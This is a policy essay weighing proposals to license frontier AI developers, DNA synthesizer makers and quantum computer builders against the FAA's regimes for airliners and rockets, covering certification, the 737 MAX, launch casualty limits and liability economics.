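# Licensing advanced AI, DNA synthesis and quantum computers on the model of aviation approval

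## What a licence is, and the proposal to require one for three technologies

A licence is government permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority that grants it can attach conditions, and can suspend or withdraw it if the holder breaks them. Drivers, doctors, banks, broadcasters and companies that launch rockets all need licences. Several people in technology and government want to require them for developers of the most powerful AI systems, and at least one proposal would also require them for makers of DNA synthesizers and quantum computers.

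That wider proposal comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They propose that the most sophisticated AI systems, DNA synthesizers and quantum computers "should be produced only by responsible certified developers". To hold a licence, a developer would have to accept binding security and safety standards, assess risks, keep records and closely monitor its systems in use. They compare this to a rocket launch, which in the United States needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that also oversees civil aircraft.

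The licence is one part of one step in Suleyman and Bhaskar's ten-step plan for containment, which they define as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down technologies. The other steps include safety research, audits, export controls on chips and treaties, and Suleyman and Bhaskar expect no single step to work alone.

Suleyman put more emphasis on aviation in the interviews he gave when the book came out. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he called modern aircraft "unbelievably safe", credited "an extremely strict licensing regime", and offered them as an example of successful containment. The book's opening pages list planes among the inventions that grew cheaper and spread everywhere, so containment in his sense is compatible with millions of people using a technology every day. He also told Axios that he saw no real harm from AI at that stage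 but would still rather act too early and slow some innovation down.

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave* (2024), found many of Suleyman's ten steps "deeply naive and unrealistic", and a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, objected that Suleyman himself admits his options are unrealistic. Mitcham and Fuchs were most critical of the idea of an Apollo programme for AI safety. They were milder about the steps for governments, including the licence, because European and American legislators had already begun to move in that direction.

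### The three technologies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the set of frontier models changes every few months. Most are built around large language models. A large language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the network and gradually changes the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. According to Suleyman and Bhaskar, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and was the largest neural network built up to then. They also say that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grew by nine orders of magnitude in under ten years. Training produces a file of parameters, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer publishes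 the file, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot take it back.

A DNA synthesizer assembles a strand of DNA from chemicals to match a sequence the user enters in the four-letter genetic code. (A sequencer does the reverse and reads an existing strand.) The strands are short, and biologists join them to make genes or longer sequences. In 2010 a team led by Craig Venter put a near copy of a bacterium's genome, made from synthesized DNA, into a new cell, which then replicated. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, but a benchtop synthesizer lets them make it in-house. Suleyman describes a seminar whose presenter said that such machines cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, would fit in a garage, and had helped bring the world to a point where one person could probably kill a billion people. The audience did not accept this. Some of their disbelief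 was reasonable, because turning a strand of DNA into a virus takes further skill and equipment, but the falling price of synthesizers does remove one obstacle.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary computer's bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both until someone measures it. Describing *n* qubits together can take 2ⁿ numbers, so describing 50 can take about a quadrillion. But measuring them yields only one string of 0s and 1s, so a quantum program has to make the wrong answers cancel each other out before the measurement. Programmers know how to do this only for some problems, including simulating molecules and factoring very large numbers. The difficulty of factoring such numbers protects much of the world's encrypted traffic.

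Physical qubits make errors constantly, and the main engineering obstacle is combining many of them into one logical qubit that can correct those errors. In 2019 Google announced that its machine had done in seconds a calculation that would take a conventional computer ten thousand years. In 2024 its Willow chip took five minutes to do another, which would take a conventional computer an estimated 10 septillion years. Neither calculation had a practical use. The consultancy FTSG (2025) judged Willow a real advance in error correction, but one that still could not solve practical problems faster and cheaper than an ordinary computer.

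### Why the authors group them

Suleyman and Bhaskar list four features that make the new technologies hard to contain. These technologies are "omni-use", meaning that one tool serves countless purposes. They improve very fast. Their impact is asymmetric, so a small group can do damage disproportionate to its size, and they act with growing autonomy. The list rests on a historical claim that almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads.

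A ban is unattractive because these technologies have many legitimate uses. Techniques that could help someone build a pathogen also help make vaccines, and a model that finds flaws in software can help either a thief or a bank. Delay is risky because the cost of matching an existing capability can fall quickly. Inflection AI could reportedly match GPT-3's language performance with a system one twenty-fifth the size, and the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022, though that is the price of reading DNA and is little guide to the price of writing it. Training the newest model costs more each year, but matching last year's costs less, so a capability that only a few companies have today may be widely available soon afterwards.

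These technologies could also harm people who had no say in their purchase or use, such as the victims of an epidemic engineered with somebody else's DNA synthesizer. Suleyman told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that continued open release of every new generation of frontier models would give "state-like powers" to small groups, perhaps to individuals. He meant models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of the day, and he thought that the release of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 had added no material risk of catastrophe. Rockets also endanger bystanders, which partly supports the comparison with them. According to SpaceNews, the main purpose of the FAA's authority over launches is to protect "the uninvolved public".

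The quantum computer fits this grouping least well. *The Coming Wave* defines its wave by AI and synthetic biology, and covers quantum computing in a chapter on the surrounding technologies, alongside robotics and energy. A summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club does count quantum computers among the things that will put power into the hands of anyone who wants it, but that is a forecast. Google's 2019 machine had to run at temperatures below those of outer space, and private individuals don't own such machines. The case for licensing their builders has to rest on what a much better machine could do, above all break codes, and hardly at all on quantum computers being cheap or widespread.

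### Licensing and its neighbours

People use the word "licence" loosely for several instruments. They differ mainly in what the authority can do before anything has gone wrong.

Registration gives an authority very little power. People must tell it who they are and what they do, but they don't have to wait for its consent. For example, someone opening a café in England must register with the local council. The council cannot refuse, but it gets a list of kitchens to inspect. Under the same kind of rule, an AI developer would have to report a large training run but could carry on with it.

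Certification is a formal finding that a product, an organisation or a person meets a stated standard. For example, a test laboratory may certify that a model of kettle will not give its user an electric shock. A private body can issue a certificate, which does not by itself prohibit anything. Certification becomes a legal requirement when a government refuses permission to anyone without it. Suleyman and Bhaskar seem to have this arrangement in mind, since they refer to "certified developers" and, in the next sentence, to those developers' licence.

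A driving licence is a licence in the strict sense. A driver who passes the test can make thousands of journeys without asking anyone, and the state keeps control by setting conditions and threatening to revoke the licence. Approval regulation is stricter, because a company can release a product only after the government has approved it based on required tests. Prescription medicines are the usual example. Even a drug company with a spotless record and a licensed factory cannot sell a new drug until the regulator has reviewed the trial results and agreed.

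Under liability after the fact, nobody has to ask permission, but whoever causes harm may have to pay for it, as a dog's owner may if it bites the postman. American amateur rocketry was once close to this. In the late 1950s James Pyle, who ran the FAA's predecessor agency, warned hobbyists that whoever launched a rocket would be legally liable if it struck an aircraft. FAA's *Amateur Rocketry* records that he did not want to discourage their experiments, but asked them to talk to safety inspectors, police and fire officials first. Liability works tolerably well when the culprit can pay for the harm, but badly when a disaster would bankrupt the company many times over, which is the usual argument for requiring permission in advance.

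*Big Government’s License to Kill Space Travel* (2024), a National Review opinion piece about delays to SpaceX's Starship rocket, rejects this argument. It distinguishes licensing from ordinary regulation, which bans harmful acts and otherwise leaves people free to proceed. It argues that danger can hardly be the crucial justification for licensing, because governments also license banks and building plots. Those examples show that governments license for many reasons, some of them poor, but not that danger is a poor reason.

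Licensing can leave a regulator with little control over licence holders. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, oversees more than three million radio licences. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the commission from 2013 to 2017, calls these licences a "blunt instrument" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. He says they put the holders' rights first and gave the regulator little meaningful oversight of how the holders behaved.

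### What a licence attaches to

A licence can cover a person or company, a product (a design that exists in many copies), one particular machine, or a single act. What it covers determines who has to apply and how often.

| The licence attaches to | Everyday example | Frontier AI | DNA synthesis | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person or company | Driving licence | The developer | The maker of synthesizers, or a company that sells DNA | The builder |
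| A product | A new medicine | A model, before release | A synthesizer design | A processor design |
| A machine | A taxi's vehicle licence | A data centre | The synthesizer in one laboratory | One installed computer |
| A single act | Permit for a street parade | A training run | One order for DNA | One computation |

The proposal in *The Coming Wave* belongs in the first row because it licenses the producer. Some of the conditions also concern individual products, since a developer must assess risks and monitor live deployments. But the company holds the licence, and on this wording it could build its next model without new approval.

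A regime that copied either of the two aviation models, rockets or airliners, would require more than a certified developer. Ground Based Space Matters' *So You Want to Launch a Rocket?* (2017) explains that US federal law requires permission to launch a rocket, to bring a vehicle back from space and to operate a spaceport, and that American citizens need permission to launch from anywhere in the world. The FAA also reviews the payload and the operator's ability to pay for damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*. For airliners, both the design and each individual aircraft need approval.

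Suleyman's own remarks from 2023 also fit more than one category in the table. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that letting an AI system update its own code should perhaps be "a licensed activity", like handling anthrax or nuclear materials. That would license an act. He also told the Financial Times, as reported by Fortune (2023), that the United States should make every buyer of Nvidia's AI chips sign up to safety commitments. That would bind anyone who acquires the hardware, including companies that never develop a frontier model.

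These differences matter most when the danger comes from someone other than the producer. Licensing the manufacturer of a DNA synthesizer affects the person using one in a garage only if the licence requires the manufacturer to vet customers or build machines that will not make dangerous sequences. Suleyman and Bhaskar separately call for screening all DNA synthesis and for "know your customer" checks on companies that connect to AI services. Open-weight models are harder to control because, once the file is public, the developer can no longer see who is running it and so cannot meet a duty to monitor live deployments. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that somebody had compared controlling open release to stopping rain by catching it in one's hands, a rebuttal he called "absolutely spot on".

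## What the FAA approves before an aircraft or a rocket flies

The FAA runs two approval regimes, and comparisons with AI often merge them. For an airliner, the agency examines the design, the factory, the individual aircraft, the airline and the pilots, to protect people on board and on the ground. For a commercial rocket, it mainly checks whether the launch is likely to hurt bystanders. The rocket doesn't have to be reliable, and several licensed rockets have exploded. *The Coming Wave* compares its proposed licence to the one for a rocket launch, but Suleyman's remark about "unbelievably safe" aircraft concerns the airliner regime.

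### What an airliner needs

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which airworthiness rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. Some rules are easy to test. An airliner's structure must bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service for three seconds without failing, so engineers put a wing in a rig and bend it. Electronics and software are harder to test because nobody can fly a prototype long enough to see a very rare fault, so engineers list what could fail, estimate how often each failure would happen and rate how bad the result would be. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be enough to cause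 it.

The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years. A new version of an old design can take a shorter route by amending the existing certificate, and older rules may still apply to the parts that haven't changed. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in 2017, amending a certificate it first issued in 1967.

A type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires showing that its factories and suppliers reliably build what the FAA approved. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design and is fit to fly. The airline needs a certificate too, and FAA inspectors review its manuals, maintenance and training before granting one. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying time, a qualification for the specific type of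 airliner, and regular medical and simulator checks.

The FAA can act on any one of these permissions without changing the others. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The agency grounded the aircraft that had the same panel and stopped Boeing from raising its production rate, but it left the type certificate in force.

Much of the system concerns what happens after approval. Manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, such as fires and faults in the flight controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that cannot make rules, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential program through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes. The FAA generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. When the FAA finds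 an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect or repair the aircraft or to change how crews fly it. Nobody may operate the aircraft without obeying the directive.

### The safety record

Flying has become far safer over the life of this system. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's worldwide risk of death per flight boarded fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly fortyfold improvement. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, until an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. US carriers had fewer than 0.15 accidents of any kind per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023, according to the Congressional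 Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

It is hard to say how much certification contributed to this improvement. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, airlines installed devices that warn crews before they fly into a hillside, and crews got better training in working together. The FAA made several of these changes compulsory, often after a crash. Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk in the group of countries with the worst record was more than thirty times that in the group with the best. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so design approval can't explain much of that gap. Supervision of airlines, crews and maintenance probably explains more, along with national wealth.

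### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. Federal law lets it appoint private individuals, including the manufacturer's employees, to determine on its behalf that a design meets the rules. At the time of the MAX inquiries, Boeing managed a unit of about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

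The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In October 2018 a faulty reading caused it to force down the nose of a Lion Air MAX until the aircraft hit the Java Sea. In March 2019 a false reading activated it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

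During development Boeing changed MCAS so that at low speed it could move the stabiliser on the tail about four times as far as originally planned. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators that reported in October 2019, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter a misfire, but hadn't tested how they would respond amid the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. In a September 2020 report, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing had known since 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet, but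 told the FAA only after the first crash.

Delegation was therefore only part of the failure. FAA engineers could have kept the review of MCAS for themselves, but they had little reason to because they believed the system was minor. In January 2020, a committee of outside experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary reached a milder verdict. It judged delegation effective overall and doubted that requiring a completely new type certificate would have made the aircraft safer.

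The FAA's powers after approval also fell short. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the agency issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser but did not name MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash happened before the software was ready. Several other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

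In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules under which the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers, but kept the practice. The FAA now has to approve the employees who do this work on its behalf, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with them. Manufacturers also have to disclose safety-critical systems like MCAS.

### What a rocket needs

Rockets have had a separate law since 1984 and do not receive type certificates. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA has no authority to regulate the design or operation of launch vehicles to ensure that a mission succeeds, although it has that authority over airliners. A company instead applies for a vehicle operator licence under Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under eCFR's *Part 450—Launch and Reentry License Requirements*, one licence can cover many launches or re-entries by the same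 family of vehicles for up to five years, and the FAA can add conditions at any time.

Four reviews come before the licence, along with a calculation of how much insurance the company must carry:

- **Policy.** The FAA asks the Defense and State Departments whether the launch would harm national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations. Applicants must disclose any foreign stake of 10% or more.
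- **Payload.** The owner describes the cargo, including dangerous materials, encryption, planned orbit and disposal. Government payloads are exempt, and the FAA leaves radio spectrum to the Federal Communications Commission.
- **Safety.** The company shows that it can launch without endangering the public, through an analysis of what could fail and where the debris would land.
- **Environment.** The FAA assesses the effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and related laws.

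The FAA must give policy approval unless it finds that the launch would do harm, but it can give safety approval only if it finds that the company can launch safely. An applicant may replace many of the technical requirements with its own method if it "clearly and convincingly" demonstrates equal safety, but it may not replace the main limits on public risk.

The company must also run a safety organisation. Its safety official monitors whether the company follows its procedures and the licence. The official has direct access to the mission director, who must deal with every concern the official raises. After each flight, the company compares the data with the assumptions in its analysis and resolves any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again.

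The FAA has 180 days to decide on an application (Mary Scott Nabers, *FAA seeks faster path for launch and reentry approvals*, 2026). That period starts only when the agency accepts the application as complete enough to review. Before then, under Part 450, the company must get the FAA to accept its methods for several difficult analyses, including the flight safety analysis. Much of the work can therefore come before the period starts, and an applicant may wait much longer than 180 days.

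### The expected-casualty test

The most important limit in the safety review is on expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would injure or kill, with each possible failure weighted by its probability. eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* caps this number at 0.0001 for the public as a whole. If a company could repeat a launch at that limit 10,000 times, it would injure or kill one person on average. The LegalFix copy of *Section 417.107*, one of the rules that Part 450 replaced, sets the same limit but doesn't count people on ships.

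A simple version of the calculation multiplies three things:

expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the total area in which falling debris would injure anyone present. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing over a region with 10 people per square kilometre, and its debris has a casualty area of 500 square metres, or 0.0005 square kilometres. A failure would cause an average of 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005 casualties. Multiplying this by the chance of failure gives 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 expected casualties for the launch, exactly the limit. A real analysis repeats this calculation for each kind of failure at each moment of flight and for each group of people below, then adds up the results. It also includes casualties from toxic releases and blast waves.

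Whether a rocket meets the limit depends heavily on where it flies. The same rocket above a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre would exceed the limit by a factor of a hundred. Above an empty stretch of ocean, it could have a 50% chance of failing and still pass easily. This is why launch sites are on coasts, and why the FAA can license experimental rockets that their own builders think may well fail.

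A separate limit caps each person's chance of becoming a casualty at one in a million. The two limits coincide in the example if the debris is equally likely to land anywhere in an area of 10 square kilometres, because 100 people live there and each faces a risk of exactly one in a million. Without the individual limit, a company could meet the collective one by putting a very high risk on a single farmhouse.

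The FAA also limits the harm a failure may cause, however unlikely the failure is. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the company needs either a way to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket, or a record of reliability that satisfies the FAA. The rocket in the example passes the main test, but it would cause 0.005 casualties on average if it failed, so it still needs one or the other. Above 0.01 casualties, an abort system has to meet a stricter standard.

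These calculations depend on population density, which comes from maps, and on the rocket's probability of failure, which can't be calculated from past flights if the rocket is new. The rules require the calculations to use accurate data and valid statistics, and to produce results at least as cautious as those from earlier accidents and tests.

### Who pays, and who is not protected

A launch that meets the limits can still go badly wrong, so the FAA also requires a minimum amount of insurance. It calculates the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss the launch could reasonably be expected to cause. For harm to third parties, the calculation includes any loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The company must insure against such harm up to the maximum probable loss, with a ceiling of $500 million. For damage to government property, the ceiling in the eCFR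 text is $100 million, or the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable price if that is less.

Above the insurance, the federal government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion at 2026 prices. The industry calls this indemnification, but the term overstates the government's commitment. Under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the government pays only if Congress has provided the money, and never for the company's wilful misconduct. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018), on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, concludes that nothing obliges the government to pay and questions why companies like the arrangement so much. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

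If the FAA underestimates the maximum probable loss, cost shifts from the company's insurer to the taxpayer, or to the victims if Congress votes no money. According to the FAA's *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FAA review its method for estimating the loss and reassess it periodically. The company, its customers, its contractors and anyone on board must bear their own losses and promise the FAA not to claim against one another or the government.

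The licence does little else to protect the people on board. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from regulating occupant safety, with narrow exceptions, so that the industry can gain experience first. The bar was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, in a copy from June 2026, gives the current end date as 1 January 2028. The FAA had argued against the latest extension. Even if the bar ends on time, rules will take years. The agency estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years to produce them.

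Until then, passengers fly by informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the known hazards, the vehicle's safety record and the fact that the government has not certified it as safe for people. It must also complete a test flight before carrying passengers. The FAA does look closely at the crew, but mainly because a pilot who blacks out could endanger people below.

The Congressional Research Service calculated that one of 36 American commercial suborbital flights with people on board had ended in catastrophe, a rate of 2.78%. That flight, a Virgin Galactic test in 2014, killed a crew member. One accident is too few for a reliable rate, but the figure is about 18,000 times the airline accident rate for 2023. As of May 2025, nobody had died on a commercial orbital flight, and no commercial spaceflight with people on board had killed a member of the public. Launch licensing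 therefore has a good record of protecting the public, though over a small number of flights. The safety of airline passengers comes from the separate system for approving aircraft.

### Starship and the argument over delay

SpaceX has tested the limits of this regime more than any other company, especially with Starship, its largest rocket. In December 2020 it asked the FAA to let a Starship prototype exceed the limit on public risk. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The agency made SpaceX investigate and suspended any tests at the site that could affect public safety until it had approved the company's corrections, but it did not fine the company.

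The first full Starship, launched in April 2023, wrecked much of its launch pad and took about 40 seconds to break up after its abort system fired. SpaceX led the investigation, as launch companies usually do, and the FAA supervised. The agency required 63 corrective actions, and the next Starship flew seven months later.

In 2024, SpaceX and the FAA disagreed over the environmental review for Starship's fifth flight. SpaceX complained that the rocket had been ready since early August, but that the FAA did not expect to decide before late November because of environmental questions the company considered trivial. The FAA replied that SpaceX had changed its flight plan and that the new plan affected a larger area than the earlier reviews had covered. It approved the flight on 12 October, more than a month before its own estimate, and Starship flew the next day.

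That September the FAA also proposed fines of $633,009 for two launches of SpaceX's Falcon rockets in 2023. It alleged that the company had used a control room and a fuel depot before the agency approved them. The total was less than 1% of the list price of one Falcon 9 launch. The U.S. Code sets the maximum at $100,000 for each violation and each day, before adjustment for inflation, so fines alone can hardly deter a company of this size. The FAA's main power is to withhold permission for the next flight, which is also why companies complain most about delays.

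Other companies shared SpaceX's complaints. The FAA introduced Part 450 in 2021 to replace four older rules with one that let companies choose how to meet its standards, but many found it slower. The FAA set up a committee under President Biden to examine the rule's shortcomings, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee jointly asked the GAO for a review, according to *Trump orders cull of regulations governing commercial rocket launches*. In May 2025 the FAA approved 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, up from five.

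Some of the burden of licensing falls on the FAA. The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026) reports that the agency received only 17 new applications in five years but 179 requests to modify a licence. Six changes to one licence took 10,747 hours of staff time, or about 1,800 hours each, while thirteen changes to another averaged about 530 hours. Companies that keep improving their rockets return repeatedly for modifications, and reviewing these can take as much work as might be expected for a first application.

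### Changes since August 2025

On 13 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for faster licensing and substantially more launches by 2030. Greenberg Traurig's *Executive order aims to accelerate commercial space development through deregulation* (2025) notes that the order singled out Part 450. Since March 2026, the FAA has issued all launch and re-entry licences under that rule, after a five-year transition in which some companies continued to use older rules (FAA, 2026). By March 2026 it had issued 14 licences under Part 450, according to AVweb's *FAA Streamlines Licensing For Commercial Space Launches* (2026).

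The largest proposed change concerns the environment. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive the requirements of 13 federal laws for launch licences. Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) lists NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act among them. Mondaq's *All Systems Go* (2026) explains that the proposal relies on a power to set aside any federal requirement that is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. Such a rule would largely have eliminated the review that prompted SpaceX's complaint in 2024.

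Five more proposals followed in October. Most would reduce paperwork, for instance by letting a company describe parts of its method once instead of for each analysis. One would slightly change the substance by letting a company count only places where people are now, not places where they might be, when it calculates whether a distant explosion could break windows and injure people.

Three more proposals in November dealt more directly with the safety limits. They would clarify when a company must abort a flight and let it switch off the abort system during some phases. They would also let companies account for a spacecraft breaking up when estimating the danger from an uncontrolled re-entry, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. The FAA accepted comments on these proposals until 9 December. In *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects a "major regulatory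 overhaul" in 2027.

None of these proposals, as the FAA and the law firms describe them, would change the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, so the total risk can grow with traffic. Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for 217 commercial launches in 2025 and that the government expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If every flight carried the maximum permitted risk, the public could expect one casualty in about 46 years at the 2025 rate and one every year at the rate forecast for 2035.

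## Whether the argument from aviation carries over

Aviation shows that government approval can exist alongside a large and very safe industry. That is not yet a reason to license other dangerous things, and people who cite aviation rarely spell out the steps in between. Their argument seems to need six premises:

1. The activity can gravely harm people who take no part in it.
2. Payment after the harm can neither deter it adequately nor repair it.
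3. The law can define the thing that needs a licence.
4. Someone can test how dangerous it is beforehand.
5. The authority can enforce the rule.
6. The gain in safety exceeds the cost.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why a government should act before anything has gone wrong, but they don't show that a licence would work. For example, a false rumour can start a bank run that ruins thousands of people who never heard it, but no authority could define, test or police rumours well enough to license them. Premises 3 to 6 therefore need their own evidence, gathered separately for AI, DNA synthesis and quantum computing.

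### Harm to third parties

Premise 1 is about third parties because customers can partly protect themselves. An airline whose planes keep crashing loses passengers. Similarly, Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition pushes AI developers to stop their models from inventing facts, since unreliable models sell badly. But buyers have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger start an epidemic.

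In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview proved that frontier models endanger computer security, including that of banks and infrastructure. He thinks biological risks may soon follow. Amodei gains if people believe his company's models are powerful, though he is also asking for rules that would bind the company. According to an autumn 2026 opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and the warning is little evidence either way, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

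Premise 1 requires a believable route from the activity to the harm, but the harm need not be likely. The FAA requires licenses even for launches that will almost certainly hurt nobody. For AI, the shortest route is through attacks on computers. With DNA synthesis, someone also has to turn the strands into a working virus. The harm from quantum computing depends on a far better machine than Google's Willow, so premise 1 is still a forecast in that case.

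### Why payment after the harm falls short

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares this kind of liability with safety rules on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

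A simple formula captures the points about payment and lawsuits. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from *p₀* to *p₁*. A company that cares only about money will take it if

*c* < *q* × (*p₀* − *p₁*) × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *H* is the harm, *A* is what the company owns, min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two, and *q* is the chance that the victims sue and win. Society gains from the precaution whenever *c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *H*.

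A company with $10 billion in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A precaution that halves this chance saves society an average of $1 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so the precaution saves it only $50 million a year, or $25 million if the victims have an even chance of winning in court. The company will therefore skip the precaution if it costs $300 million a year, even though the benefit to society is greater than the cost.

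A negligence rule narrows the gap. Under it, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves the company the whole $100 million it would otherwise expect to pay each year. That saving is still too small, and courts would have to decide what proper care means for a technology with almost no history.

Compulsory insurance also helps, provided the insurer charges careful companies less. But Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. In the example, that much cover would raise the value of the precaution to $150 million. Few companies near bankruptcy would buy it voluntarily, since part of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. Ordinary policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured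 against an AI catastrophe.

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion bill, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assets were mostly software, know-how and staff who could leave. These figures are already out of date. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A $20 billion bill would probably no longer ruin the largest developers, although a valuation isn't cash and the disaster that created the debt would also drive down the share price. A pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, which could still ruin them.

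Trout concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay is not the main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He thinks they are more afraid of falling behind their competitors, and that work on preventing rare disasters wins few customers. As evidence, he cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. Neither measures how much safety work would be enough. But if he is right, even a company that could pay for all the damage would take too little care.

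Money also can't repair some kinds of harm. It can replace a burned warehouse, but it can't bring back the victims of an epidemic.

People harmed by the misuse of DNA synthesizers or quantum computers would often be unable to sue successfully. A person who releases an engineered virus may die of it or escape identification, and the victims would struggle to prove the synthesizer's maker was at fault. Someone who uses a quantum computer to decrypt copied messages may leave no trace, so the victims would not know they had a claim.

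Shavell's point about knowledge favours liability, because AI developers know far more about their models than officials do. His later paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while companies give too little weight to harm that they may never pay for. The American launch licence already combines the two methods by limiting the risk to the public and requiring insurance.

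Premise 2 therefore holds for the largest harms and supports some kind of rule that applies before harm occurs, alongside liability, but it does not show that the rule should be a licence. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover, inspect the developers and set safety conditions. He leaves open whether this would work better than licensing. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he calls clear liability and compulsory insurance "not a substitute for regulation".

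### Carpenter and Ezell on approval regulation

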